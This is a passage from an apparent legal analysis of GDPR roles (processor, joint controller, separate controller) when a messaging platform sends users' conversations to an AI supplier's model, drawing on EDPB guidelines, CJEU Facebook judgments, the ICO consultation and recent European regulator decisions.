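If a controller and a processor have no written contract, both breach Article 28 of the GDPR. The EDPB wants the contract to do more than repeat the GDPR and to describe the data specifically. A general reference to special category data is too vague. A company that sells access to a model would struggle to write this description, because it does not know what its customers will send. The platform would have to complete it, and an accurate description would include health information and people whom users mention but who have never used the app.

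The contract must also commit the supplier to confidentiality and security, and to helping the platform answer requests. If Ben asks for a copy of his data, the platform cannot extend the legal deadline because the supplier is slow to reply. When the service ends, the supplier must delete or return the data, as the platform chooses. It may keep copies only if EU or member state law requires it, so a duty under American law alone would not be enough.

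The controller must check that the supplier offers sufficient guarantees before signing the contract and at suitable intervals afterwards. It can review the supplier's policies, outside audit reports and recognised certificates, and it has a right to inspect. The GDPR does not specify who pays for an audit, but the Board objects to charges so high that customers would never ask for one. The Board does not require a dating app with ten employees to visit a supplier's data centre, but the app must read the documents and be able to prove that it took them seriously.

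Checking gets harder when the supplier uses suppliers of its own. For example, when Microsoft first offered Anthropic's Claude models in its Copilot office assistant, in September 2025, customers that switched them on sent their data to Anthropic under Anthropic's terms rather than Microsoft's data protection agreement. In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a sub-processor and brought the models under its own agreement. At that point the models were off by default for customers in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association, and on by default for most others.

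Suppose that Ana and Ben's employer, a firm in the EU, turned on the Claude models, and that Ana asked Copilot to draft an answer to Ben's message in Teams. The employer is the controller, Microsoft is its processor and Anthropic is the sub-processor. Any company that runs servers for Anthropic is a further sub-processor. If the employer had hired Anthropic directly, it would have had to pursue Anthropic itself for any failure. Because Microsoft hired Anthropic, Microsoft is fully liable to the employer for Anthropic's failures. Liability depends on who hired Anthropic, even if Anthropic does exactly the same thing with Ben's words in both cases.

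Microsoft must also give the employer a list of intended sub-processors, with the location and task of each and proof of its safeguards. The Board does not think it is enough to provide access to a list that changes from time to time, because the processor must point out each new name. If the employer authorises sub-processors one by one instead of in general terms, its silence counts as a refusal.

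Under the default setting in Europe, nothing went to Anthropic until an administrator acted, which was better for the employer than a chance to object. The setting also affected where the data could go, because at launch the Claude models fell outside Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU. Under the guidelines, a processor may not give work to a sub-processor outside the EU if the controller's instructions rule out such transfers. An employer that had forbidden them would therefore have had to notice the conflict and change its instructions before turning on Claude.

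In Opinion 22/2024, adopted in October 2024, the Board addressed how far a controller must look down the chain of processors. The controller should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however long the chain. It must verify their guarantees whatever the risk, although the checks can be lighter when the risk is low. It may rely on information from its processor, but must ask for more if that information looks incomplete or wrong. It does not have to collect every contract between the companies further down.

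Ana's messaging platform should therefore know the name of the network company that decrypts requests on the supplier's behalf, as Cloudflare does for some requests to OpenAI. Health data in private conversations also calls for closer checks than product descriptions sent for rewriting. The supplier's claim to be a processor depends partly on these checks, because a platform that cannot name the companies handling Ben's words has not decided who has access to them.

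### When the customer can only accept or leave

The obvious objection is that an instruction should come from someone who could have given a different one. If the supplier drafts the contract, writes the documentation and designs the settings, it has in effect written the instructions that the customer signs. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked the Board during its consultation to clarify the influence of technology providers, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power. The final guidelines discuss the imbalance, but their advice is mostly that the weaker party should be careful.

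*Re-thinking the Allocation of Roles Under the GDPR* goes further and argues that joint control better describes cloud storage. It attributes the usual reading to the weight regulators give to purpose, and to their acceptance of the customer's consent as a ground for allocating the roles. If the means counted as much as the purpose, a company that designed the whole system would be hard to describe as a processor. The UK's ICO also allows for joint control where the customer lacks meaningful influence.

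A French decision about Google partly supports the objection. According to RPC's *France's CNIL Google decision clarifies joint controllership and cookie consent*, two companies are likely to be joint controllers when one designs and owns core systems that the other cannot change on its own. An AI supplier and a platform fit that description. But the two companies in the decision belonged to the same group and both approved new products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not approve features such as a messaging app's reply button.

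The suppliers' reply rests on whose interests the work serves, as one of the Board's examples illustrates. A university designs a clinical trial, and a health care provider accepts the university's plan and carries it out. The university is the controller and the provider is its processor. A cloud customer also accepts a plan that someone else wrote, but there the customer is the controller. The roles differ because the trial answers the university's research question, while the storage meets the customer's need. Drafting the plan therefore does not decide the role, and on the suppliers' view the platform is the controller because the reply button meets its need.

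Another reason to treat the supplier as a processor is to protect Ben's data. A processor may handle his message only as the controller has instructed, whereas a controller can look for its own legal ground to use the message for its own purposes. Treating a supplier as a controller because its terms are rigid would give Ben another company to complain to, but it could also give that company more freedom with his data.

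The reply is convincing for the purpose of the processing and the selection of messages, because the platform decides both. It is weaker for retention. If a supplier keeps every prompt for 30 days and refuses to change this, the platform has only accepted the retention period. The Board's storage example suggests that acceptance is enough, while its municipality example suggests that the supplier should agree to the change. A fixed log kept for the supplier's own security also raises the separate question of whether the supplier has a purpose of its own.

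IMY advises customers facing standard terms to work out whether they can comply with the GDPR under them, and not to use the service if they cannot. This is harder for a school that needs email than for a messaging platform, which can choose among several suppliers, run an openly available model on its own servers or do without the button. The platform's agreement therefore means more than the school's, even if both accepted the same terms.

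## The view that platform and AI supplier are joint controllers

Neither company could produce Ana's draft alone. The platform has the thread and decided to offer the button, and the supplier has the model and decided how it works. If they are joint controllers, both are responsible to Ben for the processing they shape together, even if their contract calls one of them a processor. This view comes mainly from two judgments about Facebook, which the Court of Justice decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR. That directive defined a controller in almost the same words.

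### A fan page and a "Like" button

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook gave page operators free statistics about their visitors, on terms they could not negotiate, and gathered the data with cookies that stayed active for two years. In November 2011 the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein ordered Wirtschaftsakademie to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company sued, arguing that it had not hired Facebook to process any data and could not influence what Facebook did, so the regulator should have acted against Facebook instead.

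The Court ruled against the company on this point in June 2018. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the company helped to determine the purposes and means of the processing by setting parameters for the statistics. For example, it could ask Facebook to process data on its audience's age, occupation or shopping habits. The company was jointly responsible even though it received only anonymous figures and used a tool that Facebook had designed. According to a case note by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH*, the Court also reasoned that the company had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies by creating the page.

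A year later, in *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU had to decide how far this kind of responsibility extends. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button made each visitor's browser send personal data to Facebook as soon as the page loaded, even if the visitor had no Facebook account and never clicked it. A consumer association sued, and the shop replied that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it. The judges split the processing into separate operations and asked who decided the purposes and means of each.

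The judges found, subject to the German court's checks on the facts, that the shop and Facebook had jointly determined the collection and transmission of the data. The shop had installed the button knowing what it did, and Facebook would not have received the data without it. The shop wanted publicity for its goods, and Facebook wanted data for its own commercial purposes, which the judges described as what it got in return for that publicity. But it seemed impossible to them that the shop had any say in what Facebook did with the data afterwards, so the shop was not a controller for those later operations.

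The shop's duties were also limited to collection and transmission. For those steps, it had to inform visitors and obtain any required consent, because the visit to its page triggered the processing and Facebook became involved too late to do so. If the two companies relied on legitimate interests, each needed a legitimate interest of its own. The German court had worried that a duty to inform would in effect ban embedded content, since a shop cannot describe processing it knows nothing about. Limiting the duty to the processing the shop decided on removes most of that difficulty.

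### From the "Like" button to the reply button

Ana's platform has far more influence than Fashion ID had. The shop added code to its site, and visitors' browsers sent the data. The platform selects the messages, writes the instruction and sends both from its own servers. After these two judgments, the argument that it merely connected Ana to someone else's model would fail.

The supplier's position is harder to settle. In both cases the Court took it as given that Facebook was a controller, and the dispute was about the smaller company that had used Facebook's tool. With the reply button, the big technology company denies being a controller, and the judgments give less guidance on that. Facebook used the data for its own commercial purposes, whereas a supplier that promises not to train on Ben's message is paid for its service instead. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines, that payment is not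 a purpose of the supplier's own.

Much therefore depends on what the platform gives in return for the model. If a supplier offers a start-up free access and may train on whatever the start-up sends, the deal closely resembles the one in *Fashion ID*, because both companies gain from the transmission and the data are part of what the start-up gives in return. They would probably be joint controllers for sending Ben's message, and the supplier would be the controller for the training. If the platform pays per request and the supplier may not train on the data, the transmission serves the platform's purpose, and *Fashion ID* gives little support for joint control.

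The limit in *Fashion ID* also applies differently here. The shop had no part in what happened after the data reached Facebook, whereas Ana's platform sends the thread to get a draft, so it remains a controller for inference. The platform has a better chance of relying on the limit for the safety log, if the supplier alone decides what the log is for.

The Court thought the shop's responsibility was even greater towards visitors who had no Facebook account. Ben is in a similar position. He uses the app, but he did not press the button and has never dealt with the AI supplier. By the Court's reasoning, the platform has to tell him about the transmission, and if it relies on his consent, it has to get that consent before sending his message to the supplier. In practice, that could mean a notice on Ben's phone revealing that Ana wants help answering him, which neither would welcome.

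### The ICO's case for joint control

In its 2024 consultation, the UK regulator, the ICO, argued for joint control on grounds that do not depend on what the supplier gains. It starts from the principle that a controller makes the "overarching decisions" about the nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing. A customer usually decides the context and purpose. For example, a law firm that uses a language model to summarise documents has chosen the problem and the setting.

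The developer of a closed model, one that customers can use but not fundamentally modify, decides much of the rest. It chooses the training data, the type of model, the safeguards, and the hyperparameters, which govern how the model learns. Its decision to keep the model closed also determines how much customers can see and change.

The next premise is that these decisions partly determine how the model will process data when someone uses it. Training data affects the behaviour of deep neural networks more than that of simpler programs, so a customer who cannot see that data has little control over accuracy or bias. Large models also behave in ways their developers did not plan, and a developer may be unable to guarantee how its model will act.

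The ICO therefore concludes that many customers lack the influence a sole controller should have. A contract that names the customer as sole controller makes it responsible for risks it may be unable to identify or manage. The customer should either get enough information from the developer to make informed decisions, or recognise that the developer controls part of the processing. Because the two companies often share objectives and influence, the ICO thinks joint control is likely to fit better than the usual controller and processor labels.

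This argument is persuasive about the content of the draft. If the model invents a diagnosis for Ben, the cause may be in its training, which the platform cannot examine or correct. The argument is much less persuasive about what happens to Ben's message. The ICO's examples of overarching decisions are the type, category and source of the data, and the platform decides all three when Ana presses the button. The model's design is also missing from the EDPB's list of essential means. The two approaches overlap most on safeguards, because a supplier that insists on a 30-day abuse log has made decisions about both security and how long to keep Ben's words.

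"Shared objectives" is also a loose test. The platform wants good drafts and the supplier wants a satisfied customer, but a payroll company and its clients have similarly aligned aims and are not usually joint controllers.

The ICO says an AI developer may still be a processor if it acts on instructions from a customer who can influence both the purposes and the means of processing. It thinks customers may have this influence when the developer tells them enough to verify compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about retention and sub-processors, but not their training data. Whether that is enough depends on whether the customer needs to understand the model or only what the supplier does with the text.

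### Eight steps and two answers

The ICO applied its reasoning to a closed model sold as a service. Company A develops the model, and company B is a customer that wants its own version.

| Step | Roles | The ICO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4. A collects training data, trains a base model, fine-tunes it on its own data and builds its own consumer app | A is the controller | A alone decides why and how |
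| 5. B sends its customers' data to A to fine-tune a version for B | B is the controller and A most likely its processor | B probably has full control of how and why A uses the data, provided B can verify A's guarantees |
| 6. A fine-tunes the model on B's data | Either B is the controller and A its processor, or they are joint controllers | It depends on whether B has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions |
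| 7. A runs B's version on A's own cloud to produce outputs for B | Either B is the controller and A its processor, or they are joint controllers | The same test, applied to the running of the model |
| 8. A uses what people type into B's version to train later base models | A is a controller in its own right | This is a new purpose, so B must agree to share the data, or the two need a data-sharing arrangement |

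Ana's button corresponds to step 7, where the ICO accepts either answer. For the joint-controller answer, the ICO says the two companies' purposes and means are "inextricably linked in terms of the outcome", even if one has less influence than the other. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines use similar language for companies whose decisions complement each other and whose processing is inseparable. But they distinguish joint controllers from a processor, which takes part without any purpose of its own. Without that distinction, the test would cover every supplier whose work is indispensable.

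The table does not quite match Ana's case, because at step 7 company B uses a version of the model fine-tuned on its own data. A platform that calls a ready-made model has had less influence on it than B has. On the ICO's reasoning, joint control should be more likely than in B's case, even though the platform has handed over less data.

Another example in the same consultation may help to decide between the two answers. Company C gets access to what people type into company B's app and analyses the sentiment of their queries. C is a processor if B has meaningful control, but could become a joint controller if B's instructions are high-level and C uses a lot of its own judgement. "Draft a short, warm reply" is also a high-level instruction. But C's consultants make decisions about B's data, whereas nobody at the AI supplier considers Ben's message. The model processes it using settings that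 its developers fixed before he wrote it.

The comparison becomes closer if the supplier sells an agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself. An agent might search Ana's older messages for anything about Ben's illness, or send a query to an outside medical site. If the supplier's design determines where the agent looks and whom it contacts, the supplier has influenced which data the button uses and who receives it. Those are essential means, so the argument for joint control no longer has to rely on how the model was trained.

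### The consultation and what followed

The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* reports 16 responses, seven through the regulator's survey and nine by email. Five of the seven survey respondents agreed with the regulator's analysis, but that is a very small group. Technology companies sent five of the 16 responses, industry groups sent four and law firms sent two.

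Developers accepted that they are controllers when they build their models. However, most of the technology companies and trade bodies argued that developers have too little influence over how customers use the models to be controllers of that use as well. Some conceded that developers might be joint controllers in certain scenarios, but said that customers' purposes are usually entirely separate from developers' own. One company argued that joint control creates confusion and that clear contracts would do more for accountability.

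The ICO kept its position. It replied that a developer's overarching decisions can influence how the model operates in use, leaving customers without meaningful control over all of the processing. It also repeated that a contract cannot override the facts. But it said the answer depends on what the customer knows and how much control the developer gives it, so some suppliers could still be processors. It rejected outright the argument from some respondents that, because customers benefit too, a developer could remain a processor while using their data to improve its own models.

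Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response* says the consultation's outcome reinforced the regulator's view rather than updating it. When the consultation opened, Kathryn Wynn of the law firm Pinsent Masons doubted that non-negotiable terms naming every customer as the controller would assign the roles accurately. Her criticism applies to the large suppliers' contracts even if most of their customers turn out to be sole controllers.

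The ICO has not changed this position since, but it has not made it formal guidance on generative AI either. In January 2026 the ICO listed controller and processor roles among the new risks of AI agents and referred readers back to the generative AI consultation. In May the ICO (2026) announced work on an AI code of practice and separate guidance on agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that who counts as the controller was one of six themes in an October call for evidence. The responses will feed into the code. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), the code is not expected to take effect until 2027. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, still described the regulator's AI guidance as forthcoming.

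### The academic argument

Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, studied companies that rent out AI capabilities to other businesses. They concluded that, "according to current practice", these suppliers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing. They also thought the suppliers' power over customers, and their part in making customers' products work, challenge the traditional division of roles.

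The reference to practice matters because the large suppliers now promise not to train on business customers' content without permission. A supplier that keeps this promise gives up one of the clearest purposes of its own for processing that content. The remaining argument for joint control concerns safety logs, fixed retention periods and the supplier's general power.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that an AI product works only because several companies pass data to one another, and that each has limited sight of what the others do. Ana's button may involve the platform, the company that built the model, a cloud host and the network company that decrypts the request. This is a good reason not to hold the platform responsible for everything, but also a reason to doubt that an agreement between the platform and the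 model's developer would cover everyone who handles Ben's message.

Other scholars doubt that influence over the technology amounts to control over the data. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that companies which only provide an AI system have no influence on a customer's specific processing, so there is no joint control without a specific contract. This is sound for software that the customer runs on its own machines, but it fits less well when the supplier runs the model, receives the text and may store it. The need for a contract is also doubtful, because *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020), a study of smart homes, reads the Court's decisions as allowing joint control to arise purely from technical settings.

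A supplier's great power over its customers also does not by itself make it a joint controller. *Getting Critical* (2022) notes that cloud providers normally count as processors, although they generally set the conditions under which their customers can comply with the law. In *Re-thinking the allocation of roles*, Fischer recommends that regulators treat cloud storage as joint control, contrary to their standard view. Treating AI suppliers as joint controllers would therefore mean changing how regulators read the law on cloud services, or explaining why running a model differs from storing a file. The best available explanation is the ICO's point about decisions made in training.

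### What joint controllers have to agree

If the platform and the supplier are joint controllers for any part of the processing, Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to have an arrangement that transparently sets out who is responsible for which GDPR duties. This includes who informs Ana and Ben and who handles their requests. The companies may name a single contact point. The arrangement must "duly reflect" their real roles and relationships towards the people concerned, and the companies must make its essence available to those people.

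The article does not require a signed contract, but the EDPB's 2021 guidelines recommend a binding document. They also suggest that it cover other duties, such as legal grounds, security, data breaches, the use of processors and transfers outside the EU.

For Ana's button, a sensible arrangement would make the platform responsible for informing both friends, since only it can reach them in the app. The platform would also receive their requests and pass on any that concern the supplier's copies. The supplier would commit to a deletion period, a deadline for finding Ben's message in its logs, and prompt warning of any breach. The app would show a short summary that names the supplier.

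Unlike a processor, the supplier would also need its own ground for processing Ben's health data, and it has no relationship with him through which to ask for consent. If it relied on legitimate interests for the rest of the thread, *Fashion ID* would require it to name an interest it pursues through the processing. A supplier that cannot name one, beyond being paid, could fairly argue that it is not a controller of the inference.

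Ben can send his request to either company, whatever their arrangement. Even if the arrangement requires all requests to go to the platform, the supplier cannot reject his request on the ground that he wrote to the wrong company.

### What joint control does not mean

The Court said in both Facebook cases that joint controllers are not necessarily equally responsible, because they may take part at different stages and to different degrees. 5RB adds that there may be only one controller at a particular stage. After the fan page ruling, the advertising trade body IAB Europe worried that such a broad idea of control might have "opened the floodgates", and saw unequal responsibility as a possible safeguard. The ICO found that some respondents to its consultation had misunderstood how joint controllers share responsibility, and explained that they need not be responsible together for everything.

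Under Article 82 of the GDPR, companies involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage it causes are each liable for all of it, even if their responsibility is unequal. If a leak of the thread harmed Ben, he could claim the full amount from either the platform or the supplier without working out whose mistake exposed his message. The company that paid could then recover the other's share. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

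### Who gains from sharing responsibility

Critics say that joint control blurs accountability because each company may leave shared duties to the other. One industry body told the ICO that the complexity of joint control could delay responses to people who ask for their data. One expert consulted for *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a study of voice assistants, doubted that an assistant could tell users who the controllers are if the companies had not settled their roles.

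The objection fairly describes what happens when companies ignore Article 26, but a processor arrangement has much the same weakness, because the platform must still get the supplier to find and delete Ben's message, and the supplier can be slow. Under joint control, Ben could at least complain to the supplier directly.

A better version of the objection is that platforms can't be sure of their role in advance. The ICO's test depends on how much influence a customer actually has, so two platforms that signed identical terms could end up with different roles, and neither would know until a regulator or court examined the matter. Yet a platform needs to know before launch whether to sign an Article 26 arrangement or an Article 28 contract. The safest course is to write down the duties step by step and cover both possibilities in the contract, which is more work for a small company than for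 its supplier.

The same industry body warned that the stronger party may use its bargaining power to shift duties to the weaker one. A large supplier could write an Article 26 arrangement that leaves a dating app with ten employees to handle every request and pay every claim. But the supplier also writes the Article 28 contract, under which the app is responsible for nearly everything from the start. Joint control helps the app in one respect, because an arrangement that misstates the companies' real roles breaches Article 26, and the supplier cannot use it to turn Ben away. The arrangement's terms may still require the app to reimburse the supplier.

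Cripps' *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence*, the law firm's response to the consultation, proposes a new category of "minority controller", between controller and processor, for AI companies that play a small part. The firm believes this could protect people adequately while sparing these companies unworkable duties. Alternatively, it suggests weakening or removing some of people's rights against them. The law already allows joint controllers to have unequal shares of responsibility, so a lighter category would matter most where an AI company owes duties directly to people like Ben, who have the least say in whether it receives their messages.

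## The view that the AI supplier is a controller in its own right

Joint control covers only what the platform and the supplier decide together. The supplier may also process Ben's message in ways that the platform did not ask for and the draft does not need, such as checking it for misuse, keeping a copy for a month or using it to test a new model. On this view, pressing the button once sets off several operations, and the supplier can be the platform's processor for the draft and a controller for the others.

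In *Fashion ID*, the Court of Justice separated the transmission of visitors' data to Facebook from what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The French regulator, the CNIL, takes a similar approach to AI. Under its guidance, a company that retrains a model with a dataset it compiled on its own initiative is a controller if it pursues its own purpose and sets the essential means. One of its examples is a video streaming platform that reuses its customer records to train a recommendation system. The company already held the records to provide its service, but training is new processing with a new purpose. A supplier that trained a model on its safety logs would also be reusing data for a new purpose, but the data would come from people who were never its customers.

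The CNIL's list of essential means is broader than the EDPB's because it includes hardware, software and security. An AI supplier decides some of these for almost every request. If that were enough to make it a controller, hardly any supplier could be a processor, so the classification has to depend mainly on whose purpose an operation serves.

### Seven operations behind one button

The table applies this test to Ana's button, assuming that the platform buys the model on business terms.

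| Operation | Who decides the purpose | Supplier's likely role | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the reply | The platform, which offers the button | Processor | The supplier's agent decides which data to collect and whom to contact, which points to joint control |
| Abuse monitoring | The supplier, when it enforces its own rules | Controller | The platform orders the checks and can stop them, which makes the supplier a processor |
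| Logging | The platform for copies that keep a conversation going, the supplier for copies that protect its own business | Processor or controller, depending on the copy | With zero retention there is no stored copy to control |
| Evaluation | Whoever wants the test result | Processor if it tests the platform's button, controller if it tests its own models | The platform and the supplier design a test together for both their purposes |
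| Training | The supplier, for a model it sells to everyone | Controller | The supplier trains a private version on the platform's instructions |
| Advertising | Whoever uses the text to choose adverts, usually the platform | None, if the platform uses its own copy | The supplier sells adverts based on the text, which makes it a controller |
| Retention under a court order | The court, in a lawsuit that involves the supplier | Probably controller | EU or member state law requires the retention, so the supplier can remain a processor |

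Because there are two kinds of logging, the same machine could hold two copies of Ben's sentence, with the platform as controller of one and the supplier as controller of the other.

Evaluation, which measures how well a model performs, is easy to overlook because it does not change the model. If the supplier counts for the platform how often people accept the drafts, it is a processor. But if it takes a sample of real conversations to compare its current model with an unreleased one, it is serving its own purposes, because the result helps it decide what to sell. A promise not to train on customers' content may not cover this second use, so a platform would need a promise that the supplier will not use the content to develop its own products at all.

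### Who abuse monitoring is for

Abuse monitoring is the most contested operation, because suppliers run it on most requests and a platform often cannot turn it off. A supplier can argue that it is part of the service. The GDPR requires processors to keep data secure, and the EDPB's 2021 guidelines let them choose the detailed security measures. The platform also benefits, because it does not want its AI feature to write threats.

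This argument works for checks that protect the platform's data, such as blocking an attacker who is trying to extract other users' messages. It is much weaker when the supplier is checking the platform. Microsoft looks for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking its rules, and Anthropic can keep content for longer than usual to enforce its usage policy. If the supplier finds a breach, it may cut the platform off. It would be odd to say that the platform had instructed the supplier to investigate the platform.

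The attacks that Anthropic cites to justify its 30-day rule are also spread over many requests. If those requests come from different customers, only the supplier can compare them, and no single customer could instruct it to do so.

Regulators look at the facts, even if the contract says that the platform instructs the supplier to monitor for abuse. The most useful fact here is probably whether the platform can stop the monitoring. A platform that can obtain zero retention has some say over the log, though not necessarily over the automatic checks. If the supplier refuses, the platform's "instruction" is little more than a condition of buying the model.

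### When a transfer becomes a disclosure

A platform does not need a separate legal ground to send data to its processor, because the processor is working on its behalf. The platform needs such a ground if the supplier also uses the data for its own purposes.

If the supplier trains its general model on Ana's thread, it has chosen that purpose itself, so it is the controller for the training and a third party in the GDPR's sense. The platform is therefore disclosing Ben's message to another controller, and it needs a legal ground under Article 6 because disclosure is itself processing. The supplier needs its own legal ground for the training. Unless an exception applies, it must also tell Ben about the training under Article 14, which covers data that a company gets from someone other than the person concerned.

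The supplier's role does not change because the platform will eventually get a better model, and the ICO rejected the argument that it does in its consultation. Every customer benefits when a supplier improves its model, including customers whose users' words the supplier never handled. The supplier also doesn't need to train on the thread to write Ana's draft.

The platform originally held Ben's message in order to deliver it. Article 6 lets a controller reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the old one, given factors such as the context, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. A safety log that the supplier deletes after 30 days might pass this test, but training a general model on a private conversation about someone's treatment is very unlikely to.

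Because Ben's message is about his health, both companies would also need an exception under Article 9, and legitimate interests are not one of them. The obvious exception is Ben's explicit consent, but nobody has asked him for it. Read strictly, Article 9 could make it unlawful to scan a private message for abuse whenever it mentions an illness, unless another exception applies. Treating the supplier as a processor would not avoid this result, because the platform would still need an exception for the health data.

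### Two exchanges between separate controllers

Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, takes applications for Deutsche Bank loans at its counters. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, reports that the two companies' written agreements named each as the other's processor. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that each used applicants' data for its own purposes and was therefore a separate controller. On 7 October 2026 it fined Poste €48,000 because its privacy notice did not tell applicants that Deutsche Bank received their data.

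The case began when the bank refused a Poste employee's loan application. According to her complaint, the bank then entered her existing debts and net income into a system that Poste's loan staff could open. Poste told the regulator that it and the bank were independent controllers, but the bank described Poste as an "external processor" in its privacy notice. Poste cited "privacy fatigue" to defend its own short privacy notice, but the regulator did not accept this.

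The Italian case has little bearing on inference, because an AI supplier that only writes a draft has no obvious purpose of its own, unlike a bank that decides whether to lend money. The case is more relevant to suppliers that train on messages or keep them to police their customers, because investigators may not accept a contract that calls such a supplier a processor. In Italy, the company that paid was the one with the incomplete notice. In Ana's case, that would be the platform.

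The Garante sometimes treats companies that work together as joint rather than separate controllers. In April 2026 it found that Poste and PostePay were joint controllers of the data in two payment and banking apps, and fined them €12.5 million in total, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*.

The other example of separate control comes from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. It requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share search data with rival search engines. The companies that could receive the data include makers of AI chatbots with a search function. The European Commission has proposed detailed rules under which Alphabet and each rival would be separate controllers. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, welcomed this in a letter to the Commission on 5 May 2026 and noted that each company would have to meet all of its own obligations.

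The planned anonymisation covers only the person who typed the search. If Ana searched for Ben's name together with the name of his clinic, the GDPR would still apply to what the search revealed about Ben. A chatbot company that received the search would owe Ben a controller's duties, even if he had never used its chatbot.

The comparison is limited because Alphabet would hand over the data to comply with the law, whereas Ana's platform sends the thread to get a draft. The Board also described its comments as highly contextual. The letter is therefore weak evidence of who controls inference, but a supplier that keeps customers' text to improve its own products is in much the same position as a rival search engine.

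### Training on conversations

A supplier that is the controller for training needs a legal ground for it, and regulators have started to say what that ground can be. On 17 November 2026 Belgium's data protection authority published a decision about an unnamed company whose app lets people create personalised chatbots. Complainants had argued that the company had no valid ground for using people's conversations to train and run its chatbots.

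In *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the Autorité de protection des données considered ordinary conversations separately from those containing special category data. It accepted legitimate interests as the ground for training on ordinary conversations. The company needed the training to make its chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant, which was a legitimate aim. Users could reasonably expect this use of their data, and the company had put safeguards in place.

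For special category data, such as information about health or sexual orientation, the authority required explicit consent, which the company did not have. It also found that the company had told users too little about how it used both kinds of data. The company updated its privacy policy on ordinary conversations while the case was under way. The authority reprimanded it and gave it four months to correct both its training on special category data and what it tells users about that training. If it misses the deadline, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches. The parties have 30 days to appeal.

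In the Belgian case the same company ran the app and trained the model, so the authority did not have to divide responsibility between a platform and its supplier. The decision is still useful for Ana's case, because a supplier that trains on her thread would also need a legal ground for doing so. The supplier would find it harder to rely on legitimate interests, because the authority gave weight to what chatbot users can expect, and Ben was not using a chatbot. He could not have expected a company he had never dealt with to train a model on what he told a friend.

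Ordinary conversations are also hard to separate from sensitive ones. Ben might write only that he will be away from Monday, and the rest of the thread would reveal why. A program that sorts the messages has to process the sensitive ones to recognise them. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them, the stricter rules apply to all of it if even one item is sensitive. A supplier that trains on whole conversations may therefore find it difficult to rely on the more lenient half of the Belgian decision.

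Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU, has taken a stricter line on private messages. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on data that AI agents and similar tools extract from people's private messages, but have now committed not to. The regulator told them that such training does not comply with the GDPR and is a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users. It was particularly concerned about people who, like Ben, write to someone who uses an AI agent and probably don't know about it.

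The Belgian and Irish positions are compatible, since the Belgian one concerns what people type to a chatbot and the Irish one concerns what they write to each other. The Irish position fits Ana's thread better because the thread is a private conversation. But that position is a regulator's statement without detailed legal reasoning, and a company that had not made the commitment could still challenge it in court.

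In Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had earlier requested, the EDPB considered legitimate interests separately for developing an AI model and for using one. It also considered how unlawful training affects the model's later use. That matters to Ana's platform even if its supplier never trains on her thread, because the model behind the button may have been trained on other people's data without a valid legal basis.

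### Advertising

The company that uses the text to choose adverts will usually be the platform. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is based on ChatGPT, but in the German dispute over advertising, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Snap Group Limited, the company that has the contract with German users. Before people first use the chatbot, they have to press "Okay" on a notice that My AI may use what they enter to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including adverts (Pfitzer, 2026, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*).

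On 17 September 2026 the Regional Court of Cologne barred Snap from using personal data from My AI chats for advertising, as described in the notice, without a legal ground. The court can impose a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that the documents the consumer organisation published do not show whether Snap has appealed. Föhlisch reports in *LG Köln* that the court required explicit consent for sensitive data even when users volunteer them.

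If Ana's platform concluded from her thread that a friend of hers is ill and showed her adverts for get-well gifts, it would be the controller for that use. The supplier would not be involved if the platform worked from its own copy of the messages. A supplier that sells adverts in its own chatbot is in a different position, because it decides the purpose itself. On 1 October 2026 LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, warned of the risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots.

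### Consumer and business terms

If Ana copies Ben's message into a free chatbot account, the supplier has no business customer to give it instructions. Ana can't usefully fill that role, because the household exemption probably covers her. The supplier decides how long to keep the text by default and what else to do with it, so it is a controller. Italy's regulator treated Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, as the controller in an April 2025 decision, according to *AI*, the EDPB's notice about the resulting fine.

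A supplier's consumer and business terms can differ a good deal. The next table gives the terms OpenAI described in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025, last updated in October). Its last column concerns a May 2025 US court order that made OpenAI keep data it would normally have deleted.

| OpenAI product | Training on the content | How long OpenAI normally keeps it | Covered by the court order? |
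|---|---|---|---|
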